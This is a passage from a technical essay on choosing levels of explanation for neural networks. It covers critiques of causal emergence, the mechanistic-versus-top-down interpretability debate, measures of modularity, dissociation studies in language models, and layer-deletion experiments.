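Hoel sent a five-page reply, and Aaronson stood by his objection. Equal weights at each scale are still sensible for an experimenter. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, points out that someone testing a light switch tries "on" and "off" without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. But the weights then come from the experimenter's choice of what to vary, so the calculation no longer depends on the system alone. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*,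 where he argues that the theory supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, one that concerns our knowledge of a system.

The measure can also favour merging states that behave differently. In one of the 2016 examples, a system in state 1 never moves to state 6 or 7, while a system in state 4 moves to one of them three times in seven. Merging both with five other states still gives the highest effective information. This is harmless if we only want to know whether the system will reach state 8, because none of the seven states ever leads there. If we care about state 7, the merged state is ambiguous, as total cholesterol is, because it combines states with different chances of leading there.

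The preferred level also depends on how long the experimenter waits. Suppose a system in state A moves to B with probability 0.05 at each step, a system in B moves to A with the same probability, and a system in C stays there. Over one step, effective information is 1.39 bits with three states and 1 bit with A and B merged, so we should keep them separate. Over 50 steps, A and B mix almost completely. Effective information is then 0.92 bits with three states and still 1 bit with A and B merged, so we should merge them. Similarly, one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building only after the temperature within each room has had time to even out.

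Hoel and others have answered some of these criticisms and revised the theory. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found that all of them could rise at a coarser scale. One, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given its cause minus its probability given the alternatives. In the four-state example, A leads to B with probability 1/3 and the other three states do so with an average probability of 2/9, so the measure is 1/9. For M leading to M, it is 1. Effective information therefore isn't unusual in favouring the merger. But the comparison also changes the effect from ending up in B to ending up anywhere in M, which is easier to guarantee.

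According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later researchers addressed misleading mergers by requiring the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a prescribed accuracy, as well as to maximise effective information. Someone has to choose that accuracy, and how much is enough depends on what the description is for.

Hoel's own revision is more far-reaching, because he gives up the idea of a single best scale. He compares each scale to a flat slice through a solid object and asks how much each one adds. His new score is determinism minus degeneracy, the old effectiveness, without the term for the number of states. For our four-state system the results are:

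| Description | States | Effective information (bits) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| A and B merged | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| A, B and C merged | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first merger adds 0.17 to the score and the second adds 0.42. Both gains count as contributions to how the system works, and Hoel considers a system more complex if its gains are spread over many scales. Merging does not always help. In a six-state example in *Engineering Emergence* (2025), one grouping scores only 0.13, while pairing the states suitably makes their transitions more predictable and less alike.

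Hoel also reports that the new score can rise even with consistent weights, which was Aaronson's condition. In the four-state system, consistent weights give both descriptions 0.81 bits, but the new score divides this by log₂ of the number of states, which is 2 for the detailed description and 1 for the merged one. The score therefore doubles, from 0.41 to 0.81. The rise reflects the larger share of distinctions that matter in the merged description, but it doesn't show that the merged description has more causal power in total.

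For anyone who still wants a single level, Hoel suggests either choosing the most detailed description that reaches the highest score or restoring the term for the number of states. In the system where A and B slowly change places, the first rule merges them even over one step, raising the score from 0.88 to 1, while the second keeps them separate. To choose between the rules, we have to decide whether we care about telling A from B. We can use causal emergence to find which distinctions in a system are idle, but even its most recent form doesn't determine how much detail we need.

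### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that interpretability researchers have chosen the wrong level. They see large models as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour arises from too many interactions for anyone to work it out from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast storms by following molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation of a large model could be both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp, because if the model's abilities had a short description, programmers could have written the program themselves. They add that years of work on small parts have yielded little practical benefit, and recommend starting from patterns spread across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable in the model's behaviour.

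Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, because mechanistic explanation isn't tied to the lowest level. A weather front or a pattern across a whole layer of a network can be part of a mechanism, just as a molecule can. This is a good answer to the comparison with meteorology, but it doesn't address the argument about length. That argument is much stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one thing it does. Doctors, for example, can explain why a kidney patient is anaemic without a complete account of the human body.

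Some researchers used to set a much stricter standard. Around 2016 the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that understanding AlexNet, a network that classifies images, would require "some understanding of these 60 million numbers", meaning its weights. By that standard nobody understands a gas, because nobody can follow all of its individual molecules.

The same article describes how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules and trained on the same records recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well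 that asthma appeared to protect them. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. Studying their weights might have identified the neurons responsible, but it would not have explained the mistake, which came from the hospital's policy.

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, goes further than Hendrycks and Hiscott by recommending a search for laws that hold across whole models, as the laws of thermodynamics hold across gases. It cites signs that differently trained models develop similar internal patterns. A commenter objected that a single rhyming sentence can sometimes make a model ignore its safety training. A variable that averages over millions of weights would not reveal that weakness.

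Neither starting from the top nor starting from the bottom is right in general. Finding the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma required looking beyond the network, while the effect of the rhyme probably depends on details that a summary of the whole model would leave out.

### Stating what is to be explained

People often pick a level before they have settled on a question. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but the alternative Sutton had in mind was robbing, say, grocers.

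Hu and colleagues advise researchers to specify what they want to explain precisely enough to show what sort of organisation the explanation has to capture, and then to look for evidence at neighbouring levels. Combined with Garfinkel's point and Yablo's, this suggests a procedure:

1. Describe the behaviour, including the inputs on which it occurs and those on which it fails.
2. State the contrast: why does the model do this rather than what?
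3. State the intervention wanted, such as a change to the training data, an edit to one fact, or an alarm that sounds when something happens.
4. Choose a unit that differs between the two sides of the contrast and that someone could change in the way required. Treat it as a hypothesis.
5. Test one level up and one level down. If a larger unit has much more of the effect, the chosen one is too small. If a small piece of it has nearly all the effect, it is too large.
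6. Repeat the test on new inputs and, if possible, on other models, and be ready to change the unit.

An explanation may hold at one level and fail at another. Hu and colleagues cite studies of neural networks in which a procedure stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A description of the procedure would therefore still apply from one model to the next, though a list of the components would not.

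Testing neighbouring levels can also reveal that the obvious parts are the wrong ones. Nautilus recounts a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an automated search to design an electronic circuit that could distinguish two tones. Some of the components the circuit needed were not wired to the rest. They affected it through weak electromagnetic interference, so anyone who relied on the wiring diagram would have removed them and broken the circuit.

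Here are three questions about GPT-2 small that lead to different units.

*Why is the smallest version of GPT-2 worse at predicting text than the largest?* OpenAI trained both on the same collection of web pages. It reported that the smallest scored 46 per cent on a test of guessing the last word of a passage from a novel, while the largest, which has about 1.5 billion weights, scored 63 per cent. Because we are comparing two whole models to decide how big a model to train, the natural unit is the whole model, described by its number of weights. This description would be too coarse if, for example, adding a few attention heads to the smallest model closed most of the gap.

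*Why does it score "Paris" above "Rome" after "The capital of France is"?* We are comparing two inputs to the same model, so the model's size can't explain the difference. If we want to change this one response, we could start by patching attention heads from this sentence into the one about Italy. Suppose that patching all 12 heads in a layer raises "Paris" by 8 points relative to "Rome", and that patching just one of them raises it by 7. The layer is then too coarse a unit. If a single direction in that head's output produces nearly all of the 7 points, the head is too coarse as well. But if no head produces more than 1 point by itself, we should go back to the layer or look for a group of heads that work together.

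*Why does a compressed copy keep repeating itself when the original doesn't?* Engineers often save memory by rounding a model's weights. Storing each of GPT-2 small's weights in 4 bits instead of 32 shrinks the model from about 500 megabytes to about 62. The two copies differ only in small rounding errors, and the engineer wants to know which weights to store exactly, so the units to try are small groups of weights, perhaps even single ones. The engineer can restore the original values one layer at a time, then in smaller and smaller parts of whichever layer makes the most difference. If restoring any tenth of the weights repairs about a tenth of the damage, the damage doesn't come from any small group, and the engineer should round all the weights less severely.

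## Testing whether a network has separable parts

An engineer who traces a compressed network's errors to a few weights has found one fault. To test whether a network has parts the way a body has organs, researchers look for two properties, which don't always occur together.

A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. It has functional modularity if damage to a group impairs one ability and spares others. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, look for groups with both properties. In the body, a kidney has both. The immune system has only functional modularity, because it has no clear boundary, but when it fails, people catch infections and can still digest their food. Simulations by Clune and colleagues showed that a network can also have only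 structural modularity, since its clusters may have no function of their own.

### Counting connections

The standard measure of structural modularity is called Q. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a good division of a network puts most of its connections inside groups. Counting those connections isn't enough, because a single group containing everything would get the best score. Q therefore subtracts the number we would expect if the connections ran at random and each node kept the number it has:

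Q = (1/2m) × the sum, over all *i* and *j* in the same group, of (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

Here *m* is the number of connections in the network, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes *i* and *j* are connected and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of connections node *i* has. The sum counts every pair in both orders and also pairs each node with itself.

Take six nodes, A to F. A, B and C all connect to one another, as do D, E and F, and one more connection joins C to D. If we divide the network into these two triangles, six of the seven connections are inside a group, a share of 0.857. The seven connections have 14 ends, and each triangle has seven of them. A random connection would therefore have both ends in the first triangle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and likewise for the second, so we would expect a share of 0.5. Q is the difference, 0.357. Other divisions of the same network do worse:

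| Division | Share of connections inside groups | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.36 |
| AB, CD, EF | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.08 |
| One group | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Six groups of one | 0.000 | 0.173 | −0.17 |

There are 203 ways to divide six nodes into groups, so a computer can try them all. Large networks have too many possible divisions to try, so programs improve a division step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best one. The scores of 0.42 and 0.18 that Clune and colleagues reported come from a version of Q for connections that have a direction.

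To apply Q to a trained network, researchers treat neurons as nodes and use the size of each weight instead of a 0 or 1. Soligo and colleagues found that the usual search works badly on small layered networks they trained to move through a grid. Neurons in these networks connect only to neighbouring layers, and each input feeds many neurons. As a result, the search produced groups that covered too few layers and cut across the direction information flows. They added a simpler measure called isolation, the share of a group's total weight that stays inside it. Each triangle in our example has three connections inside and one that leaves, so its isolation is 0.75.

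Transformers are harder still, because their neurons affect one another through the residual stream. In the notation we used for GPT-2 small, neuron *i* directly affects a neuron *j* in a later layer to the extent that vⱼ · wᵢ differs from zero. The model has about 623 million such pairs, and after training, hardly any of them have a product of exactly zero. Attention heads also carry information from neurons at one position to neurons at another. Anyone computing Q for a transformer must first decide which of these links to count.

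### Clusters and branches in image networks

A value of Q or isolation means little without a baseline. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan and colleagues trained small networks, removed the least important weights, divided the neurons into four groups and measured how much weight ran between the groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer at random and measured again, repeating this 320 times. The trained networks often had clearer groups than all 320 shuffled copies. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, this would happen for only about one network in 321.

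*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extends the comparison to networks trained without this pruning. These networks typically had clearer groups than untrained networks, and often clearer groups than shuffled copies of themselves. The shuffled copies are the better comparison, since a few large weights among many small ones will produce some clustering wherever they are. The effect was modest, though, and the 2020 paper describes even the pruned networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

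A cluster of weights might not have a particular function, so *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) examines whether parts of a network's computation are specialised. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) instead groups neurons by what they do from the start, applying the modularity score Q to a table of similarities between neurons rather than to a table of weights. Neurons in the same layer can then belong together even though no weight joins them.

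The designers of some image networks split a layer into branches, short sequences of steps that run side by side and can't use one another's results until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues reported in *Branch Specialization* that related functions gather in the same branch. The earliest case they knew of was AlexNet, which its designers had split between two graphics processors. One half learned mostly to detect edges of any colour, and the other mostly to detect colours. InceptionV1, a later image classifier, has a layer with 30 features related to curves, and all 30 are in one of the layer's four branches, according to a summary of the article in the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*. Voss and colleagues suspected that the cause was a feedback loop during training, in which the earlier and later steps of a branch reinforce each other's specialisation.

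They also claimed that such groups exist in networks without branches, and that the branches only make them visible. Bozoukov (2025) found more specialised branches in later layers of InceptionV1, and found that similar features tended to be in branches with the same filter size from one layer to the next. Filter size, which the engineers chose, determines how large a patch of the image a neuron responds to. This is a reason for caution about the claim, because curves may gather in one branch simply because its filter size suits them. If so, there would be no reason to expect them to form a group in a network without branches.

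### Double dissociation

Damaging one group of neurons isn't enough to show that it is specialised. Suppose ablating it ruins a model's arithmetic but not its grammar. Arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would ruin it first. We can rule this out if ablating a different group ruins the grammar and spares the arithmetic. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls it neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. For example, some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and a 1997 study describes a person who could recognise faces but not objects.

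### Four kinds of task in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for double dissociations among 46 tasks in six language models. The models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion weights. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object would float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as predicting how someone would feel after losing a competition. In people, each of these four domains relies largely on its own network of brain regions.

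Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly and had different correct answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". To find the neurons responsible, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching every neuron separately. It gives each neuron the score

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

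The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference for "are" over "is", its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron that responds to the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 2,000 neurons, that means about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two such lists chosen at random would share about two, so even arithmetic and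 social reasoning have many more neurons in common than chance would produce.

Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and interfered with them while the model did another task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The results for each domain were:

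| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Drop on other tasks in domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence for a separate group is clearest for language. For social reasoning, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from overlap.

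In one example, a model answered a question about how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. It gave the right physics in faulty grammar when its language neurons were off, and reached wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences when its physical-reasoning neurons were off.

The drops in the table probably overstate how much the models depend on these neurons. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they used an average activation instead, in a model with 32 billion weights, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Damaging a domain's neurons still affected that domain's tasks more than others, but the model kept most of its performance without its most important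 neurons.

The groups also have no clear boundary. When each list contained the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but with the top 5 per cent it was only 1.4 times as high. Han and colleagues note that longer lists share more neurons for purely mathematical reasons, but ablation also showed weaker separation with longer lists. Ablating the top 5 per cent for one domain lowered performance in the others by 16.6 points.

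The four groups are also mostly in the same middle and late layers, though the language group has many neurons in early layers too. Removing a block of layers would damage all four groups at once.

### How much the four domains explain

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small to check whether their tasks or method had produced the groups. GPT-2 does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones, usually because it ranks the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in every large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The three kinds of reasoning therefore seem to separate only in models that can do them. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so the difference could be due to size rather than ability. A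 small model that had learned to reason, or a large one early in training, would be a better control.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain why they share neurons. But when Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the meaning of their prompts, the match with the four domains scored at most 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by shared neurons, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Similar formats are harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, and most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so some shared neurons may handle the form of the answer. However, arithmetic tasks written in digits used many of the same neurons as those written in words.

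A larger concern is that Han and colleagues took the four categories from neuroscience and chose tasks to fit them, though experimenters haven't tested many of these tasks on people in a brain scanner. The program that recovered the domains from shared neurons did so without the tasks' domain labels, but it was set to make four groups. Tasks chosen to contrast English with Chinese, or recalling a fact with copying one, might have produced equally clear groups that cut across the four domains. The experiment shows that these domains are a useful way to divide the models' abilities, but not that they are the best way.

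Even so, the result is stronger than biology led us to expect, since training doesn't penalize active neurons or connections. Han and colleagues suggest that the pressure to separate comes from interference instead. A model processing a detective novel must follow its grammar and reason about its suspects at the same time without mixing up the two. If the same neurons did both, each correction to one ability during training would also disturb the other. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

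### Looking beyond neurons

Han and colleagues looked only for separate sets of neurons. Two functions can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one function reads their activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8) while another reads them along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). If the activations are (3, 1), the readings are 2.6 and −1.8. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the readings to 0.8 and 0.6, and setting the second to zero also changes both. But removing only the part of the activations along (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which changes the first reading to 0 and keeps the second at −1.8.

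Saha and colleagues turned this into a series of tests. Each looks for two groups of coordinates, one for each function, and puts whatever remains in a third:

- By neuron: the program may only sort the neurons into groups.
- By rotation: it may first rotate the axes, as in the example above.
- By general linear map: it may also stretch and skew the axes, which helps when the two directions are not at right angles.

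The tests are nested because sorting neurons is a special case of rotating the axes, which is a special case of applying a linear map. The strictest test a network passes therefore indicates how its functions are arranged.

They scored each division by ablating one group at a time:

score = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

They counted negative results as zero. If ablating group A lowers performance by 40 points on its own task and 5 on the other, and ablating group B lowers it by 30 points on its own task and 10 on the other, the score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

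The main experiment used recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step and keep a running state. Each network held this state in 256 neurons and learned 11 simple tasks. Earlier researchers had found that whether neurons specialised depended on the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. With softplus, which pushes negative inputs close to zero, most neurons specialised. With tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1, most neurons took part in many tasks, and they concluded that the tanh networks were not modular.

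Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have nothing in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The scores were:

| Network | By neuron | By rotation | By linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks therefore contained separable parts that no selection of neurons could reveal. (A perfect search would never score lower with a linear map than with a rotation, so the slight fall for softplus reflects the difficulty of finding the best map.)

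A program with enough freedom to redraw the axes might separate anything, so Saha and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When they tried to separate two tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the score never rose above about 0.05. They also trained ten tanh networks to report either motion or colour, given evidence about both. The learned linear maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. These results make it unlikely that the separation is an artifact of the method.

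The motion and colour networks also showed that we can conclude little from reading information out of activations. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion quite well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and barely changed accuracy on colour.

Saha and colleagues tested larger models by retrieval, although their abstract describes content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, as dissociating "under subspace ablation". In the vision test, each image had 99 others with the same content in a different artistic style and 99 with the same style but different content. The researchers looked up each image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In one vision model, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style about 16 times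 as often as neighbours in the content subspace did when the program could use a general linear map, 7 times as often with a rotation, and 1.1 times as often with neurons alone. Language models of up to 1.5 billion weights showed a similar pattern when sentences had to match either a paraphrase or a sentence with the same grammar.

Retrieval shows that a model's activations contain the two kinds of information in separable form, but not that the model uses them separately. The motion direction is a reason not to assume that it does. Saha and colleagues propose ablating the content subspace to test whether this impairs object recognition but not texture judgements. Until someone does this, their case for functional modules depends on the recurrent networks. In some runs on a vision model, the map also stretched one direction about ten thousand times as much as another, and it isn't obvious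 that the model's later layers could separate the information so finely.

The two studies are compatible. Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in one domain, and Saha and colleagues found that these share neurons but occupy different subspaces. Broad abilities may separate by neuron, and the narrower abilities within them only by direction. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model and tasks.

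### Groups without categories chosen in advance

Researchers can let a program find a network's categories instead of borrowing them from neuroscience. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of every neuron in three language models from the Qwen2.5 family on a varied collection of texts. Their program sorts neurons and texts into shared groups, so that each group's neurons are especially active on its texts. It regroups the neurons while keeping the texts fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

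The groups were interpretable. When the 3-billion-weight model had ten groups, one seemed to deal with programming and another with writing. With 20, programming split into groups such as debugging and system programming, and writing into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-weight version, a simple classifier given only the activity of each of 15 groups on a text identified the text's category 82 per cent of the time.

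But Yu and colleagues set the number of groups at 5, 10, 15 or 20. The program received a higher score for groups of similar size and had to put each neuron in exactly one group. The method therefore assumes that groups don't overlap, whereas Han and colleagues measured overlap. The program's score can't be used to choose the number of groups, because it fell each time the number increased, even as the groups became more sharply active on their texts. The classifier gives a rough answer, because it did no better with 20 groups than with 15. Yu and colleagues grouped neurons that were active together, so the groups may include many that respond to programming without helping the model to program. Ablation would identify these neurons.

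All these methods are meant to find parts that serve one purpose and not others. A network might also have a large part that serves nearly every purpose. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace, which is a candidate for a large structure defined by its function rather than its position. Damage to such a structure should impair many abilities at once, as losing blood does, so a double dissociation between tasks would be the wrong test for it. A better test would be to predict which tasks need the workspace, and then check whether damaging it spares only the others.

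### Are these modules like organs?

We used the examples of hearts and kidneys to develop several criteria for judging any proposed part. The modules in these studies meet some of these criteria well and others poorly.

Simon's rooms were useful units because of the strong interaction within each one, and this is the property for which the evidence in neural networks is weakest. Han and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on the answer and didn't measure how much they affect one another. Neurons in the same layer of a transformer can't affect one another directly, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. The formal-reasoning group may be more like the islets of the pancreas, many small units doing related work side by side, than like the chambers of a heart. The best evidence of dense internal connections comes from the small networks that Filan and colleagues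 studied, and the groups there were not very distinct.

A kidney has only a few connections to the rest of the body, but a group of 2,000 neurons in a large language model can read thousands of numbers from the residual stream and write to all of them, and no one has shown which of these matter. The subspaces of Saha and colleagues are closer to the kidney in this respect. In the networks that judged motion and colour, a subspace of 15 of the 256 dimensions was enough to separate one function from the other.

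"Formal reasoning" is much vaguer than "a filter that regulates the blood". It has some predictive value, because the neurons that Han and colleagues selected on one task also mattered for other tasks in the same domain. But it doesn't specify what the neurons do with the numbers they receive, so nobody could build a substitute from it. None of these studies tried the equivalent of dialysis, in which something built differently takes over a module's work. It is also doubtful that the top 0.1 per cent of neurons is a whole organ, because the models responded only mildly to average activations. Those neurons may be only the most active part of a much larger organ, or other neurons may provide backup, as a second kidney does.

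The modules are most like organs in how consistently they appear. All six models showed the same broad pattern. When Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they shared, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This shows that abilities group together in similar ways across the models. But although a surgeon can find the same artery in two patients, no one has yet matched individual neurons across these models.

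Thomas Dooms's impression that networks lack the natural divisions of a body is therefore right when the comparison is with hearts and kidneys, which have far simpler connections and which doctors can replace. It is less convincing for the immune system, which, much like the language neurons, has a recognisable function but no boundary. A body contains both kinds of part, and nobody has measured a body and a language model on the same scale, so calling networks "less modular" is still a judgement based on the best examples of each. The most direct way to change that judgement would be to replace a group such as the language neurons with a short program and find that the model still worked.

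## Describing a network by its layers

Engineers build a network's layers, so nobody has to search for them. They choose how many layers a transformer has, give each one the same arrangement of heads and neurons, and stack them, so that only the weights differ. Everyone therefore agrees on where a layer begins and ends, unlike the scattered language and reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found. Engineers can also add or remove a layer with a small change to the program. But what the network does may not divide along the same boundaries, and the residual stream is a particular reason to doubt that it does.

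### What a layer adds, and what deleting it removes

Number the layers from 1 to *n*, and let xₖ be the vector in the residual stream after layer *k*. If cₖ is everything that the layer's heads and neurons add, then

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + cₖ

and the vector at the end is

xₙ = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each layer adds a correction to a shared vector. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" has to raise the score of "Paris" by 10 points. One layer could add all 10, or ten layers could add one point each, with the same result. In the second case, no single layer produces the answer. One layer can also serve many functions, since its correction may combine changes in hundreds of directions. The neurons that Han and colleagues linked to grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning were largely in the same layers.

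Deleting layer *s* means setting xₛ equal to xₛ₋₁, so that the next layer reads whatever layer *s* would have read. This takes cₛ out of the sum, but it also changes what every later layer reads and therefore what it adds. If c′ₖ is what layer *k* adds after the deletion, the final vector changes by

−cₛ + (c′ₛ₊₁ − cₛ₊₁) + … + (c′ₙ − cₙ)

The first term is the missing correction. The others show how much the later layers depended on it, or made up for its absence. If we only measure the model's accuracy after the deletion, we can't tell a layer that makes a large correction from one that makes a small correction that many later layers build on.

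### Deleting, replacing, swapping and repeating

Besides deleting a layer, a researcher can replace it with a copy of another, swap two layers, or run one twice. A stream of one number shows how the results can differ. In the first example below, layer A adds 3 to the stream and layer B adds 1. In the second, A doubles the number and B adds 1. In both, the stream starts at 10 and A originally comes first.

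| Test | Question | A adds 3, B adds 1 | A doubles, B adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 14 | 21 |
| Delete B | Can the network do without B? | 13 | 20 |
| Replace B with a copy of A | Can A do B's job? | 16 | 40 |
| Swap A and B | Does their order matter? | 14 | 22 |
| Run B twice | What does B do to its own output? | 15 | 22 |

In the first example, swapping the two layers doesn't change the result, but neither can replace the other, and deleting either one changes the result. Calling them "equivalent" because they passed the swap test would therefore be wrong about both replacement and deletion.

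The same problem arises in real models. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared replacement and swapping by measuring how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities. The measure, KL divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. Garcia counts two layers as similar if replacing either with the other produces an average divergence below 0.10, a fairly generous standard.

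GPT-2 Medium, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and so 276 pairs. On 100 short prompts, 98 pairs fell below 0.10, including most of the pairs within layers 3 to 12. The first and last layers stood apart, with a divergence above 2 in every pair that included either one. (Garcia also writes that only one of the 23 neighbouring pairs exceeded 0.10, which can't be true if layers 22 and 23 differ by more than 2.)

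Deleting a layer made the network's predictions worse even when that layer was very similar to another. Garcia measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Deleting layer 5, from the most similar pair in the network, raised perplexity by 5.1 per cent. Deleting layer 15, from outside the similar group, raised it by almost the same amount, 5.4 per cent, and deleting layer 13 raised it by 6.5 per cent. These figures add up to 17.0, but deleting all three layers together raised perplexity by 22.3 per cent. The extra terms in the equation explain how this can happen, because each deletion changes the input to the remaining layers.

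In Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, the choice of test determined which layer looked safe to remove:

| How the layer was chosen | Layer | Rise in perplexity after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping changes the output least | 17 | 2.5% |
| At random | 10 | 6.6% |
| Activations most similar to another layer's | 7 | 9.6% |
| Replacement changes the output least | 32 | 11.2% |

Two of the three methods did worse than the single random choice of layers. Similar activations are a poor guide because two layers can have similar effects on the stream while computing different things. When Garcia removed three layers, perplexity rose by 48 per cent if the replacement test had picked them and by 10 to 15 per cent if the swapping test had. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did equally well, even though they picked different layers. Nobody can yet predict whether the tests will perform differently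 on a given model, so an engineer who wants to delete layers should delete them and measure how much worse the model gets.

Neighbouring layers can differ greatly in how much they affect a network's performance. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 6 raised perplexity by 74 per cent, almost eight times as much as deleting layer 7.

### Stages across the depth of a model

The first and last layers of GPT-2 Medium were unlike the rest, as one would expect if a model works in stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in several models. The models still performed well when the changes were in the middle layers, but badly when they were at either end. They proposed four stages. In the first, which they call detokenization, a model combines fragments of words into representations of whole words. It then builds up features of the text, such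 as what a passage is about, while making little progress towards predicting the next token. In the third stage it turns those features into candidate predictions, and in the last it sharpens the prediction by removing features that have become noise.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, describe the first stage more exactly in one model, Llama2-7B. Using patching, they located the process for English in layer 1. Attention brings information from the earlier fragments of a word to the last one, sometimes through intermediate fragments, and the neurons combine it with what the stream already holds there. This is the strongest case for comparing a layer to an organ, because the layer's two steps work closely together on one job. But the explanation still depends on treating attention and neurons separately.

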